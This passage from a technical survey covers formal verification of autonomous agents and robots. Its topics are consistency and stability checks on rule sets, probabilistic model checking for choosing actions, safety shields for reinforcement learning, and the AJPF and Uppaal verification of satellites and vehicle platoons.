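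The compression sometimes fails. Bryant points out in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of variables, although many formulas that occur in practice have diagrams of reasonable size. The size also depends on the order of the variables. If a formula requires 20 variables to equal 20 others, the diagram has 60 tests when each variable comes right before its partner, but more than a million when all the partners come at the end. Most programs slow down by several orders of magnitude when a diagram no longer fits in main memory, according to Sølvsten and van de Pol (2025) in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory*. Their own software is designed to work from disk, and its speed hardly depends on the amount of memory, but it takes about ten times as long as conventional software on diagrams that do fit.

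### Finding the shortest counterexample

A designer needs to know how a clash comes about, and a short explanation is easier to follow. Qu and Veres therefore have MCMAS keep the reachable states in layers. Layer 0 contains the initial states, layer 1 the new states reachable in one step, and so on. The program looks for the first layer that contains a clash, then goes back through the earlier layers, picking one predecessor from each.

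In the worked example, layer 0 contains the two initial states. Layer 1 contains one new state, with a true, b false and c true. The combined guard a ∧ ¬b is true in this state, so the shortest counterexample is a single step from the initial state in which a is true. For an unstable rule set, the program first finds the loops in which the values repeat forever, then the shortest path into each loop.

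### How fast the check is

Qu and Veres compared the formulas with the direct algorithms on rules that connect 32 variables in a ring. Each variable copies the value of the one before it, except the first, which takes the opposite of the last. Only the first variable is known at the start. They then enlarged the model by adding one to ten more rings, in which every variable is known.

| Variables | Reachable states | Consistency, formula | Consistency, direct | Stability, formula | Stability, direct |
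|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 0.049 s | < 0.001 s | 1.884 s | 0.001 s |
| 160 | 4.3 × 10^40 | 0.310 s | < 0.001 s | 10.381 s | 0.002 s |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10^69 | 1.154 s | < 0.001 s | 38.216 s | 0.010 s |
| 352 | 2.7 × 10^98 | 2.242 s | < 0.001 s | 73.112 s | 0.022 s |

In the largest model, checking stability took 73 seconds with the formula and 0.022 seconds with the direct algorithm, which was more than 3,000 times faster. A robot that has to react to its surroundings usually cannot wait 73 seconds, though a designer can. A check that takes 0.022 seconds would fit into the Sheffield car's reasoning cycle of 0.1 seconds.

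However, these rings are close to the easiest possible case for the direct algorithms. In a ring, two rules with opposite assignments can never apply together, because one requires the previous variable to be true and the other requires it to be false. Every combined guard is therefore impossible, and the consistency check finishes without examining any states. The stability check is also quick. A ring never settles, because the first variable takes the opposite value of the last. The algorithm therefore has no settled states from which to search backwards and can immediately report that the rules are unstable.

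The number of states is also misleading. Every combination of values in the additional rings is an initial state, which multiplies the number of states by 2^320, or about 2 × 10^96. The original ring contributes only 126 states. A decision diagram needs no tests for variables that can take any value, so the diagram of the reachable states is no bigger with ten additional rings than with one.

The times also seem to leave out generating the reachable states, since Qu and Veres describe the figure of under a millisecond as the time it took to build the combined guards. The benchmark still shows that the direct algorithms avoid a lot of unnecessary work. Finding out how long a check takes in practice would require timing irregular rule sets written for real robots, including some that clash and some that settle only after many steps.

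### A household robot and a rolling object

Qu and Veres use a household scenario to show how a robot could apply the check while operating. Something appears to be rolling across a table. It may be a glass, which will fall and break unless the robot stops it, or a light effect, which the robot should leave alone.

Some of the robot's rules describe simple physics. A rolling object will fall unless it is stopped, and it will break if it falls. Other rules express values. A broken object is useless, and letting an object become useless is a wrong action. Stopping an object means handling it, and handling something that is not there is a sensing error. The robot's goals are to keep the object usable, act correctly and sense correctly.

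Suppose the sensors report both a rolling object and a light effect. The robot adds each possible action to the model in turn:

- If it does nothing, the object falls, breaks and becomes useless, so the robot has acted wrongly.
- If it stops the object, the rules clash. The robot is handling what may be a light effect, so its sensing is wrong, but its goals require correct sensing.

In the counterexample, the variable "proper sensing" stays unknown for one step and then branches into true and false. The published rules never set this variable to true, so the goals must enter the model in some way that Qu and Veres do not show.

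The robot responds to the counterexample by collecting more sensor data. Under two additional rules, "rolling" becomes false if the new data do not confirm the rolling object, and "light effect" becomes false if they do not confirm the light effect. Both rules overwrite known variables, which only the relaxed definition allows. The robot can now decide, unless the new data confirm both the rolling object and the light effect. In that case it has to look again or consider another action, and it may not finish before the glass reaches the floor.

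Sometimes a robot has to act while some of its observations are uncertain. For safety-critical situations, Qu and Veres require that an action break no rule under any combination of values of the uncertain observations. With five uncertain observations, there are 32 combinations to check for each action. The actions that pass are permitted, and the robot chooses among them by other means, such as planning.

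The same scenario can also show instability. A designer might add two plausible rules: if the object is going to be useless, stop it, and if it is not, do not stop it. Once the robot decides to stop a glass, it concludes that the glass will not fall, break or become useless, so it decides not to stop it. But then the glass will fall, break and become useless, so the robot decides to stop it again. It changes its decision every four steps and never settles. No two of the rules involved clash, so only the stability check detects the problem.

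A robot with little processing power might apply only one rule per step, chosen at random. This prevents clashes, but the contradictory rules remain and chance decides between them. It can also affect stability. One of Qu and Veres's examples settles after six steps if the rules apply together, but can loop forever if they apply one at a time, because the robot could keep failing to select the one rule that would break the loop. Qu and Veres exclude such cases with a fairness condition, under which a rule that gets infinitely many chances to apply must apply infinitely often. Fairness does not help in another of their examples, where the rules can disable the one rule that would break the loop. A designer therefore has to check the model under the same update scheme that the robot uses.

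A robot could also leave the check to a more powerful computer, but then it would have to trust the answer. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, present a model checker that answers questions about its own computation, so that a weaker machine can verify the result without repeating the work. In their tests, verification took at most 3.6 seconds, and the probability of accepting a wrong result was below one in a million. Their model checker took almost six times as long on average to find the result as NuSMV, an established model checker. That slowdown is acceptable at design time, but several seconds of verification would be too slow for a moving car.

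### Consistent rules can still be dangerous

Neither consistency nor stability has anything to do with whether the rules are good. Suppose a car has only one rule about pedestrians:

pedestrian close → normal speed

This rule set is consistent and stable, because a single rule cannot clash with itself and nothing changes after the first step. Even an empty rule set would pass both checks. However, a car that follows this rule will drive at normal speed towards anyone in its way. The consistency check would expose the mistake only if the designer had also written the correct rule, pedestrian close → ¬normal speed, which clashes with it.

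Safety therefore needs a formula of its own, such as

AG ¬(pedestrian close ∧ normal speed).

If "normal speed" is unknown at the start, the bad rule violates this formula after one step, and MCMAS can return that step as a counterexample. If "normal speed" is instead a known variable, the car may already be driving at normal speed when the pedestrian appears. The formula then fails in the initial state even with the correct rule, because the rule needs one step to take effect. In that case, the designer could use AG(pedestrian close → AF AG ¬normal speed), which requires the rules to end up at a lower speed whenever a pedestrian is close.

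*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helps lawyers, doctors, ethicists and engineers write rules for robots. It checks for conflicts between rules and, separately, for "insufficiency", meaning that a robot could obey every rule and still do something undesirable. Users have to list the undesirable behaviours, called "concerns", themselves. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) evaluates the method on several rule sets and reports 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations. It also reports 38 concerns that the rules failed to prevent, with at least one in every case study. Some of these were false alarms, but the result suggests that even rules written by experts often allow dangerous behaviour.

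Rules can also be too strict. A car that always stops satisfies the safety formula but never parks, so the designer needs a second formula, such as EF parked. Rules can have gaps as well. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a way to check ethical rules for incompleteness, redundancy, contradictions and circular reasoning.

Deadlines are harder to include, because a Boolean evolution system has no clock. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot that must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If its user has fallen and does not want help, another rule forbids the call for four minutes. If the alarm goes off one minute after the fall, the robot must call by minute three but may not call until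 minute four. Calinescu and colleagues find this conflict with a model checker that represents time, and they suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Checking a Boolean version of the same rules would reveal a conflict whenever an alarm coincided with a refusal of help, but it could not show that a shorter ban solves the problem.

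## Choosing an action by probabilistic model checking at run time

A rule set can pass every design-time check and still permit several actions in the same situation. The mine-clearing boat may return to a missed patch immediately or after finishing its route, and a car near a pedestrian may slow down or stop. The agent then has to predict the outcome of each option and choose one.

### The procedure

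An agent that chooses by model checking does the following in each reasoning cycle:

1. It reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and applies its logical rules.
2. It lists the permitted actions. In LISA, these are the plans whose trigger has just occurred and whose context holds.
3. If the list has only one action, it takes that action. If the list is empty, it falls back on a default, such as stopping.
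4. It sets the starting state of its probabilistic model to the present situation, including its beliefs, plan indices and counters.
5. For each permitted action, it makes that action the first step in the model and runs a query, such as the probability of completing the mission.
6. It compares the results using a selection rule and starts the winning action.
7. In the next cycle, it begins again with new sensor readings.

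Step 5 is necessary because Pmax=? returns a single number, not a score for each option. The agent can also look up the results for the states each action leads to. PRISM's *Property specification* says that its "filters" give results for states other than the initial ones. If an action has several possible outcomes, its score is the average of their results, weighted by probability.

The choices after the first action stay open, and Pmax is based on the assumption that the agent will make them as well as possible. That is reasonable for an agent that runs the same query in every cycle. But if the query has a deadline, such as "within 100 steps", the agent has to lower the step limit as time passes, or the deadline moves later with every cycle.

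### Two uses of the answer in LISA

Izzo and colleagues propose two ways of using the results. In one, the model checker is a module of the agent, like its path planner, and runs a set of prepared queries. A function then turns the results into beliefs. For example, if the probability of finishing the mission fell below 0.5, the function could add the belief "Mission unlikely to succeed", which would trigger a plan to head home.

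This works even if the agent never has to choose between plans, so a DTMC is enough. It also fits well with the design-time check, because the new belief is just another variable, and a logical model checker can try both of its values however the agent arrived at them. But if the probability hovers around the threshold of 0.5, the belief will keep appearing and disappearing, and each change can trigger a plan.

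The other use of model checking is inside the plan selection function, which takes the current beliefs and applicable plans, sets the model's starting state, runs the query and picks the plan most likely to succeed. Because LISA generates the model from the agent's program, the programmer does not have to write a new selection function for every agent. This method needs an MDP, and an agent that has one can use both methods at once.

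### Solving a small model by hand

In an invented example, a pedestrian stands between a car and a free parking space. The car can wait or drive around the pedestrian.

- If it waits, the pedestrian moves away with probability 0.5 and the car gets to the space. Otherwise nothing changes.
- If it takes the detour, it gets to the space with probability 0.9. Otherwise another driver takes the space first.
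- Once beside the space, the car parks with probability 0.8. With probability 0.19 a pedestrian blocks it again and it is back where it started, and with probability 0.01 another driver takes the space.

Let *x* be the highest probability of parking from the starting position, and *y* the same probability from beside the space. Then

*x* = max(0.5*x* + 0.5*y*, 0.9*y*) and *y* = 0.8 + 0.19*x*.

The two terms in the maximum correspond to waiting and taking the detour. If waiting is better, the first equation gives *x* = *y*, and the second then gives *y* = 0.8/0.81, or about 0.988. The detour's term would be 0.9 × 0.988 = 0.889, so waiting is indeed better.

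A large model has too many combinations of choices to try them all. Model checkers can instead solve a linear program or improve a strategy step by step, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that most use value iteration. This method starts by giving the goal a probability of 1 and every other state a probability of 0. It then repeatedly updates these values by putting the previous ones into the right-hand sides of the equations. After *k* rounds, the values are the exact probabilities of reaching the goal within *k* steps.

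| Step limit | Wait | Detour | Beside the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.850 | 0.961 |
| None | 0.988 | 0.889 | 0.988 |

The detour looks much better than waiting when the limit is two steps, but worse when it is three or more. An agent that looks only a short way ahead can therefore choose differently from one that looks further, even if both use the same probabilities.

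Without a step limit, value iteration only approaches the true answer, so it needs a stopping rule. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention variants that guarantee the result's accuracy. This guarantee matters when two actions have nearly equal scores, as in the fourth row, because a small error could reverse their order.

### A boat with two areas to survey

Izzo and colleagues give a larger example in their earlier paper. A survey boat with 15 units of fuel has to explore two areas, A and B, each divided into blocks. Exploring a block takes one unit in good weather and two in bad weather. Travelling from the base to an area, or between the areas, takes one unit. In each round, the weather in each area is bad with probability 0.1. If the weather is bad where the boat is but good in the other area, the boat may cross over. Each plan's score is the probability of completing the mission from the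 state the plan leads to.

The printed PRISM program for this example has a mistake in its rule for leaving Area B:

```
Ps: (b1'=b1+1) & (oil'=oil-2) + (1-Ps): (s'=2) & (oil'=oil-1)
```

In Area B, the boat stays and explores another block with probability 0.6 (`Ps`), using two units of fuel. With probability 0.4 it should cross to Area A, but the rule sets `s'=2`, which means Area B, so the boat uses one unit of fuel and stays in Area B. The corresponding rule for Area A is correct.

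The program also has no rule for bad weather once the boat has finished one area, so the first bad weather in the second area stops the modelled boat forever.

These mistakes change the agent's decision. If both areas have five blocks, they are interchangeable, so it should not matter where the boat starts. But in the printed program, the probability of exploring everything is about 0.61 if the boat starts in Area A and 0.59 if it starts in Area B. Because of one wrong digit, an agent that picks the higher probability would always start in Area A. With both mistakes corrected, the probability is about 0.98 for either start.

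The program also treats the boat's decisions as random. It picks the first area by a coin toss and chooses at random whether the boat crosses in bad weather. The scores therefore describe a boat that will decide at random from then on. In the corrected program this makes little difference, since good decisions would raise the probability only from 0.983 to 0.987, but in other missions the options could be ranked wrongly. An MDP would avoid this because it does not assign probabilities to the boat's decisions.

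Suppose a designer makes that change too. The boat has just arrived in Area A with 14 units of fuel, and the weather is bad there but good in Area B. If it stays and explores a block, it has 12 units left for nine blocks and one crossing. If it crosses, it has 13 units left for ten blocks and another crossing. Either way it has two units to spare, enough for bad weather in two of the remaining blocks. But staying leaves one block fewer to explore, and its probability of success is 0.947, compared with 0.930 for crossing, so the boat should stay.

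### Why the likeliest trace can mislead

In the same paper, Izzo and colleagues suggest a shortcut. A planner generates several sequences of actions, and PRISM receives the negation of the query, in effect the claim that the mission cannot succeed. PRISM then produces counterexamples, starting with the most probable. Each counterexample is a trace (a single course of events) in which the mission succeeds. The agent takes the first action of the most probable trace.

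Choosing the plan with the most likely single successful trace can miss the plan that is most likely to succeed overall. Suppose plan 1 succeeds through one trace with probability 0.40, and plan 2 succeeds through any of three traces with probability 0.25 each. This shortcut picks plan 1 because 0.40 is greater than 0.25, even though plan 2 succeeds with a total probability of 0.75.

The error favours plans with few random events, because every random event splits a plan's successes among more traces. Adding a coin toss that has no influence on plan 2 would still split its three traces into six, each with probability 0.125, without changing the plan's chance of success. In the corrected two-area model, the most likely successful trace has good weather in both areas in all 11 rounds and a probability of only about 0.10, while the mission succeeds with probability 0.98.

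Izzo and colleagues cite Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, for these counterexamples. Han and colleagues find the most probable path by solving a shortest-path problem, but they treat it only as the strongest single piece of evidence that a bound fails. A full counterexample may need many paths whose probabilities together exceed the bound. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, warn about the same problem that affects the shortcut. In their example, the system goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6, yet the six most probable paths all go left because the right branch's probability is divided among very many paths.

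It is also doubtful whether PRISM could produce such traces at the time. PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* describes counterexamples for CTL formulas, for which any path to a bad state is enough. In an exchange on PRISM's user forum about extending this feature (Zhou and Parker, 2015), Parker, one of PRISM's developers, writes that some types of probabilistic counterexample exist but are not yet in the main release. The agent does not need such traces, because a query for each plan gives that plan's total probability of success, as in the procedure above.

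### Which number should decide

Even with correct probabilities, the agent's choice depends on the selection rule. The table adds invented probabilities of parking to the earlier example in which a pedestrian may walk into the car's path.

| Action | Collision | Parks without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Slow down | 0.012 | 0.85 |
| Stop | 0.003 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximises the probability of success drives on. It treats every failure alike, so losing the parking space counts as much as hitting someone. An agent that minimises the probability of a collision stops, and may never park. An agent that puts a bound of 0.05 on the probability of a collision rules out driving on, then slows down because that is more likely to succeed than stopping. This third rule seems the most sensible because it keeps the safety requirement separate from the goal.

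In a more dangerous situation, the collision probabilities might be 0.30 for driving on, 0.25 for slowing and 0.20 for stopping. An agent that picks the lowest probability stops, without checking whether that risk is acceptable. With a bound of 0.05, no action qualifies, so the agent needs a fallback. It may still stop, but it could also sound the horn or hand control to a person. The designer has to specify this fallback and include it in the design-time check.

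The goal can also be to minimize or maximize an expected quantity. Izzo and colleagues let programmers attach rewards to actions and percepts in the agent's program, so that PRISM can calculate, for instance, a plan's expected fuel use. The agent could then pick the plan that uses the least fuel among those whose collision probability is within the bound. Without any bound, that plan might be to do nothing. "Expected time until parked" is also a poor measure if the car may never park, because the average is then infinite. Calculating the expected total over a fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

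PRISM can also handle a bound and a goal in a single query. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe "multi-objective" queries, which optimise one quantity over all strategies that satisfy the other requirements. The result can differ from checking each action separately, because a strategy may choose at random. In the first table, a car that drives on with probability 0.79 and otherwise slows down has an average collision probability of almost exactly 0.05, and it parks slightly more often than one that always slows. This satisfies the bound, but few people would accept a car that chooses at random whether to slow down. A designer can avoid this by applying the bound to each action.

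### Whose choices Pmax resolves

The open choices in an MDP can be the agent's own or, as PRISM's manual notes, those of an unknown environment. A model that contains both kinds of choice can give misleading answers. Suppose the designer does not know how likely a pedestrian is to cross, so the model leaves this open. The probabilities of parking without a collision are:

| | Pedestrian stays back | Pedestrian crosses |
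|---|---|---|
| Car drives on | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Car waits | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Pmax=? maximises the probability over the pedestrian's choices as well as the car's, so it returns 0.99 and favours driving on. Pmin=? minimises it over both and returns 0.70. The car can guarantee a probability of 0.85 by waiting, but neither query returns this value.

A stochastic game separates the car's choices from the pedestrian's. In the turn-based games that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Value iteration then takes the maximum in the car's states and the minimum in the pedestrian's. The query ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬collision U parked] returns the highest probability of parking without first colliding that the car can guarantee whatever the pedestrian does, which is 0.85. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can evaluate this query. According to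 its *Property Specification*, the players outside the named group have the opposite objective.

If the car has only one decision to make, it can get the same answer without a game by running Pmin=? for each action and taking the action with the higher result. This doesn't work if the car has more decisions to make afterwards, because Pmin=? also takes the worst case over the car's own later choices.

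The game is pessimistic, since real pedestrians do not try to get in the way. If 80% of them stay back, driving on succeeds with probability 0.932 and waiting with 0.89, so driving on is better. The model should therefore use probabilities, as the Sheffield car's does, when the designer has good data on pedestrians, but a game is safer than guessing the probabilities. In LISA's MDP, the choice between plans is the only open choice, so Pmax does not depend on a helpful environment. It would if a designer replaced an uncertain probability with an open choice, because Pmax would then be calculated as if the environment made that choice in the agent's favour.

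### Shields for learned policies

Many agents have no rules to check. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a program by trial and error, rewarding good results, to produce a policy that picks an action in each state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model checker to block the policy's riskier actions. With a shield, the model checker determines the permitted actions and the policy chooses among them, whereas in LISA the rules determine the permitted actions and the model checker helps to choose.

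For each action *a*, the model checker calculates the lowest probability of a safety violation that is still achievable after taking it. The shield permits *a* if

*δ* × risk(*a*) ≤ lowest risk of any action,

where *δ* is a number from 0 to 1. With *δ* = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with *δ* = 0 they all do. In the dangerous situation above, with risks of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, a shield with *δ* = 0.75 blocks only driving on. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. But this relative rule is strange when a completely safe action exists. The lowest risk is then 0, so for any *δ* above 0 the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a million, although it would accept a risk of 0.25 when the alternative is 0.20.

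*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield with an absolute limit on risk. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits the safest action and any others with a similar risk. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) also considers an absolute limit, with the safest action as the fallback. Its shield calculates risks while the agent is running. For example, as a robot drives down a corridor, the model checker evaluates the turns at the end for every position that other robots might have reached by then.

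Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while being chased by ghosts. Across 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the win rate was 84% with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts it was 40% against 4%, and with three it was 7% against 1%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although it scored much higher with it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The learner was also very simple, so these figures probably exaggerate how much a shield would help a better learner.

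A policy trained behind a shield may depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments they behaved less safely once the shield was off than agents trained without one. A shielded agent never experiences the consequences of the actions that the shield blocks. They tried giving negative rewards for blocked actions, but the problem remained. They conclude that the shield should stay on when the agent is in use.

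### Small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two decisions. Each time, it can take a safe action or one with a 0.1 probability of disaster, and at the end it faces a further unavoidable risk of 0.1. Suppose the total risk must not exceed 0.2. Taking one of the optional risks gives a total of 0.19, so the model checker reports 0.19 for the risky action at each decision, and a limit of 0.2 permits it both times. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of 0.271.

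An agent that applies a bound separately in each cycle, as in the procedure above, has the same weakness. It could instead keep a running total of the risks it has chosen to take, as Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield does. In the example, the unavoidable risk leaves a budget of 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09 of it, so the shield blocks the second.

Even this does not always work. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and each room contains a safe action and a fatal one. The total risk must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action only in the left room has a risk of exactly 0.5, which meets the limit, but one that would take it in both rooms is certain to die. If the agent is in the left room, the shield cannot tell these two agents apart, because it never observes what the agent would have done in the right room. The optimistic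 shield permits the fatal action in both rooms. Heck and colleagues use a model of this form to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged in all models.

They therefore developed shields that guarantee the limit but sometimes block a policy that would have been safe. One of these shields at first permits only the safest actions. After each run, it adds some of the choices it blocked, provided the total risk stays within the limit. In a power-management model with a limit of 0.01, a version of the *δ*-shield allowed every choice a reward-seeking agent made, and the risk was 0.479. The new shield kept the risk to 0.010 and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted only the safest actions. In a drone-delivery model with a limit of 0.2, the new shield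 allowed 73% of choices, compared with 16% for the safest-actions shield.

The impossibility result applies because a shield has to work with any policy, whereas LISA's designer knows how the agent will choose. If the plan selection function always picks the same plan in the same state of the model, the designer can put those choices into the MDP, which turns it into a Markov chain. P=? [F collision] then gives the probability of a collision over the whole mission, and the designer can tighten the bound on each decision until that probability is acceptable.

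## Other ways of dividing the verification

LISA's design-time results apply to a PRISM model that does not behave exactly like the agent's program. For example, in rough seas the modelled boat can run a plan twice where the real agent would run it once. Program model checking avoids this mismatch because the checker runs the agent's own code instead of a translation. But it is slow, so researchers have combined it with other tools that handle time, motion and chance.

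### Running every branch of the agent's code

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a program model checker for BDI agents. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run. When the program could continue in several ways, for example because a message may or may not have arrived, the machine follows one branch, then goes back and follows the next. Programmers write the agents in languages such as Gwendolen, whose interpreters are Java programs. AJPF runs the interpreter through every branch, so it covers everything the agent could do in the test environment. The checking happens before deployment, so it does not slow down the running agent, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out.

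AJPF checks properties written in linear temporal logic, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Extra operators refer to the agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and last action (A). For example, □(A accelerate → B safe) means that whenever a car accelerates, it believes it is at a safe distance from the car in front.

Dennis and colleagues use AJPF in four steps:

1. They list everything that can reach the agent from outside, such as sensor readings and messages.
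2. They connect the agent to a test environment that supplies these inputs at random, and AJPF follows every combination.
3. They check a property of the agent's beliefs and decisions.
4. They write assumptions about the real world as separate logical statements, and deduce what the whole system will do if these are true.

One of their examples is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. A theorem prover then deduces that the robot will find the person, given three assumptions about the world: the robot sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, it is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.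 Readers can see this assumption in the theorem, whereas in a detailed model of the world it might be hidden in the code.

The method also found mistakes in a program that controlled satellites flying in formation and had already run in simulation and on physical test satellites. Model checking showed that the program lacked plans for some rapid changes, such as a thruster that breaks just after the satellite abandons its manoeuvre, or one that breaks again after a successful repair.

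However, the number of input combinations limits how much AJPF can check. With no thruster failures, it explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could break, it explored 16,609 states in 1 hour and 19 minutes. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to prove that a satellite still reaches its position if its thrusters break and the repairs work. This required extra assumptions about each thruster, which made the formula too large to process, so they let only one thruster break. The designer therefore often has to leave out some inputs, though the published results list the ones that remain.

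### Connecting the decisions to the physics

For a car with adaptive cruise control, Dennis and colleagues could build on an existing proof. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to show that a car will not hit the one in front if it accelerates only at a safe distance and otherwise brakes. The safe distance depends on both cars' speeds, their brakes and their reaction time. But the proof uses a very simple model of the car's decisions, which allows any acceleration within the limits and does not include goals.

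Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent whose goals are to drive at the speed limit, overtake slower cars and return to the left lane afterwards, as British traffic rules require. They used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes that is safe. The random inputs included a driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

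This division uses each tool for what it does well, but neither tool checks whether the agent's belief "safe" is true. Suppose the software that calculates the safe distance omitted how far the car travels during its reaction time. At 30 metres per second with a reaction time of one second, the result would be at least 30 metres too short. AJPF would still prove its property, because the agent would accelerate only when it believed that was safe. This calculation and the sensors it relies on therefore need separate verification.

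### Exporting the agent's state graph

AJPF spends most of its time running Java code to find the agent's states, and it repeats this for every new property. In *Two-stage agent program verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) use AJPF to find the states once and export them as a graph for another model checker. Each state has a number, arrows to its possible successors, and a list of which statements of interest are true, such as "the leader believes it has informed satellite 1". The export leaves out everything else about the Java program.

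They tested this on the leader of a satellite formation, using Spin, a widely used model checker for linear temporal logic. The six properties became steadily more complex:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF export | Spin | Export and Spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
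| 6 (most complex) | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

The export saves almost no time for a single property, but it is worthwhile when the designer reuses the graph for others. The graph for property 6 contains every statement that the other five need, so one export and six Spin runs would take about 23 minutes. AJPF alone took 80 minutes for the first five properties and ran out of memory on the sixth.

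The exported graph can also include probabilities. Dennis, Fisher and Webster added a Java component for random choices. In normal operation it picks one option according to the given probabilities, but under AJPF it follows every option and labels each branch with its probability. PRISM can then read the graph as a Markov chain.

One example is an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects 90% of approaching collisions. AJPF proves that the aircraft always takes evasive action if it *believes* that a collision is coming. PRISM calculates that the aircraft takes evasive action with probability 0.9 if a collision *is* coming. The difference comes entirely from the radar. Since the programmers entered the 0.9 themselves, this result mainly tests the translation. A version with 22 plans and an air traffic controller also gave 0.9. The method would be more informative for a system with several unreliable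 parts, where the answer isn't obvious from the inputs.

Generating the graph remains slow. AJPF took 19 seconds to produce the largest aircraft model, which has 408 states, and the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of states. At that rate, AJPF would take three and a half hours to produce a model as large as the mine-clearing boat's, which has about 270,000 states. PRISM built the boat's model in 38 seconds. The comparison is rough because the programs and computers were different, but the gap is large enough to explain why LISA's designers chose translation.

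Exporting has other drawbacks. When AJPF checks that an event eventually happens, it can stop exploring a branch once the event occurs, but a graph for general use has to include every branch to the end. A certification authority would also have to approve a second tool, which can be expensive. PRISM can find the agent's best plan from LISA's MDP, but not from the exported model, because that model is a Markov chain.

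### Adding time: vehicle platoons

AJPF has no clocks, so it cannot check whether a manoeuvre finishes within a minute. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, needed timing checks as well as the checks AJPF can do. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader's permission. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen position to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then grants permission. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand, automatic speed control brings it closer to the vehicle in front, and automatic steering takes over once they are less than 20 metres apart.

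Kamali and colleagues split the verification like this:

- To check an agent's decisions, they run its real code in AJPF and replace everything around it with a simplified version that has no clocks. A message that really arrives within three seconds can arrive at any time in this version.
- To check the timing, they model the whole platoon in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. A small automaton replaces each agent's code. It sends and receives the same messages and commands but has no beliefs or goals.

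If both checks succeed, the complete platoon provably has both sets of properties. The simplified surroundings allow everything the real ones do and more, so a decision property that holds in every case they allow also holds in reality. Replacing the agents does not affect the timing properties, because the agents' code contains no delays.

The proof has two conditions. First, no property may mix beliefs with time, which rules out "the agent believes within five seconds that it has permission". Second, the small automata must send and receive exactly what the code would. If one of them lacked a behaviour that the code has, Uppaal could miss a failure. Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand, wrote formulas describing their behaviour and used AJPF to verify these formulas on the code. This check is useful, but it covers only the behaviour that the formulas describe.

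The agent check took about 12 hours, while Uppaal checked the properties of a leader and three followers in less than 3 seconds. One of the AJPF properties is that a vehicle which never receives the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. As long as the agent keeps its goal of joining, this property also covers the actual requirement, which is that the vehicle must not change lane before it receives the agreement. The agent's choice cannot depend on whether an agreement will come later, so if it ever changed lane too early, AJPF would also find a branch in which the agreement never came, and the property would fail there.

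The timing results are harder to accept. According to the paper, opening or closing a gap takes 10 ± 5 seconds, changing lane 20 ± 5, and approaching the vehicle in front 10 ± 5. Joining involves opening the gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds, but the property verified in Uppaal is that it takes 50 to 90. Leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds by the same calculation, but the verified range is 30 to 50. Both verified ranges would be right if the short steps took 10 to 20 seconds and the lane change 20 to 30, so the Uppaal model probably uses different times from the text. Such slips are easy to make when building a model by hand, and the theorem that joins the two checks would not reveal them.

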